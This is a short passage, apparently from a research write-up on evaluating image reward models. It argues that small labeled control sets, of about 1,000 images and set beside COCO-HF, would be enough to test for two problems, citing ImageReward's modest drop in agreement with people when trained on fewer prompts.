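Neither control would need much labeling. When Xu, Liu and colleagues trained ImageReward on about 1,000 prompts instead of 8,000, its agreement with people fell by only 2 points, to 63.1%. COCO-HF has 1,000 images, so a second set that size, with labeled photographs from outside COCO and comparisons between different images, would be enough to start testing for both problems.
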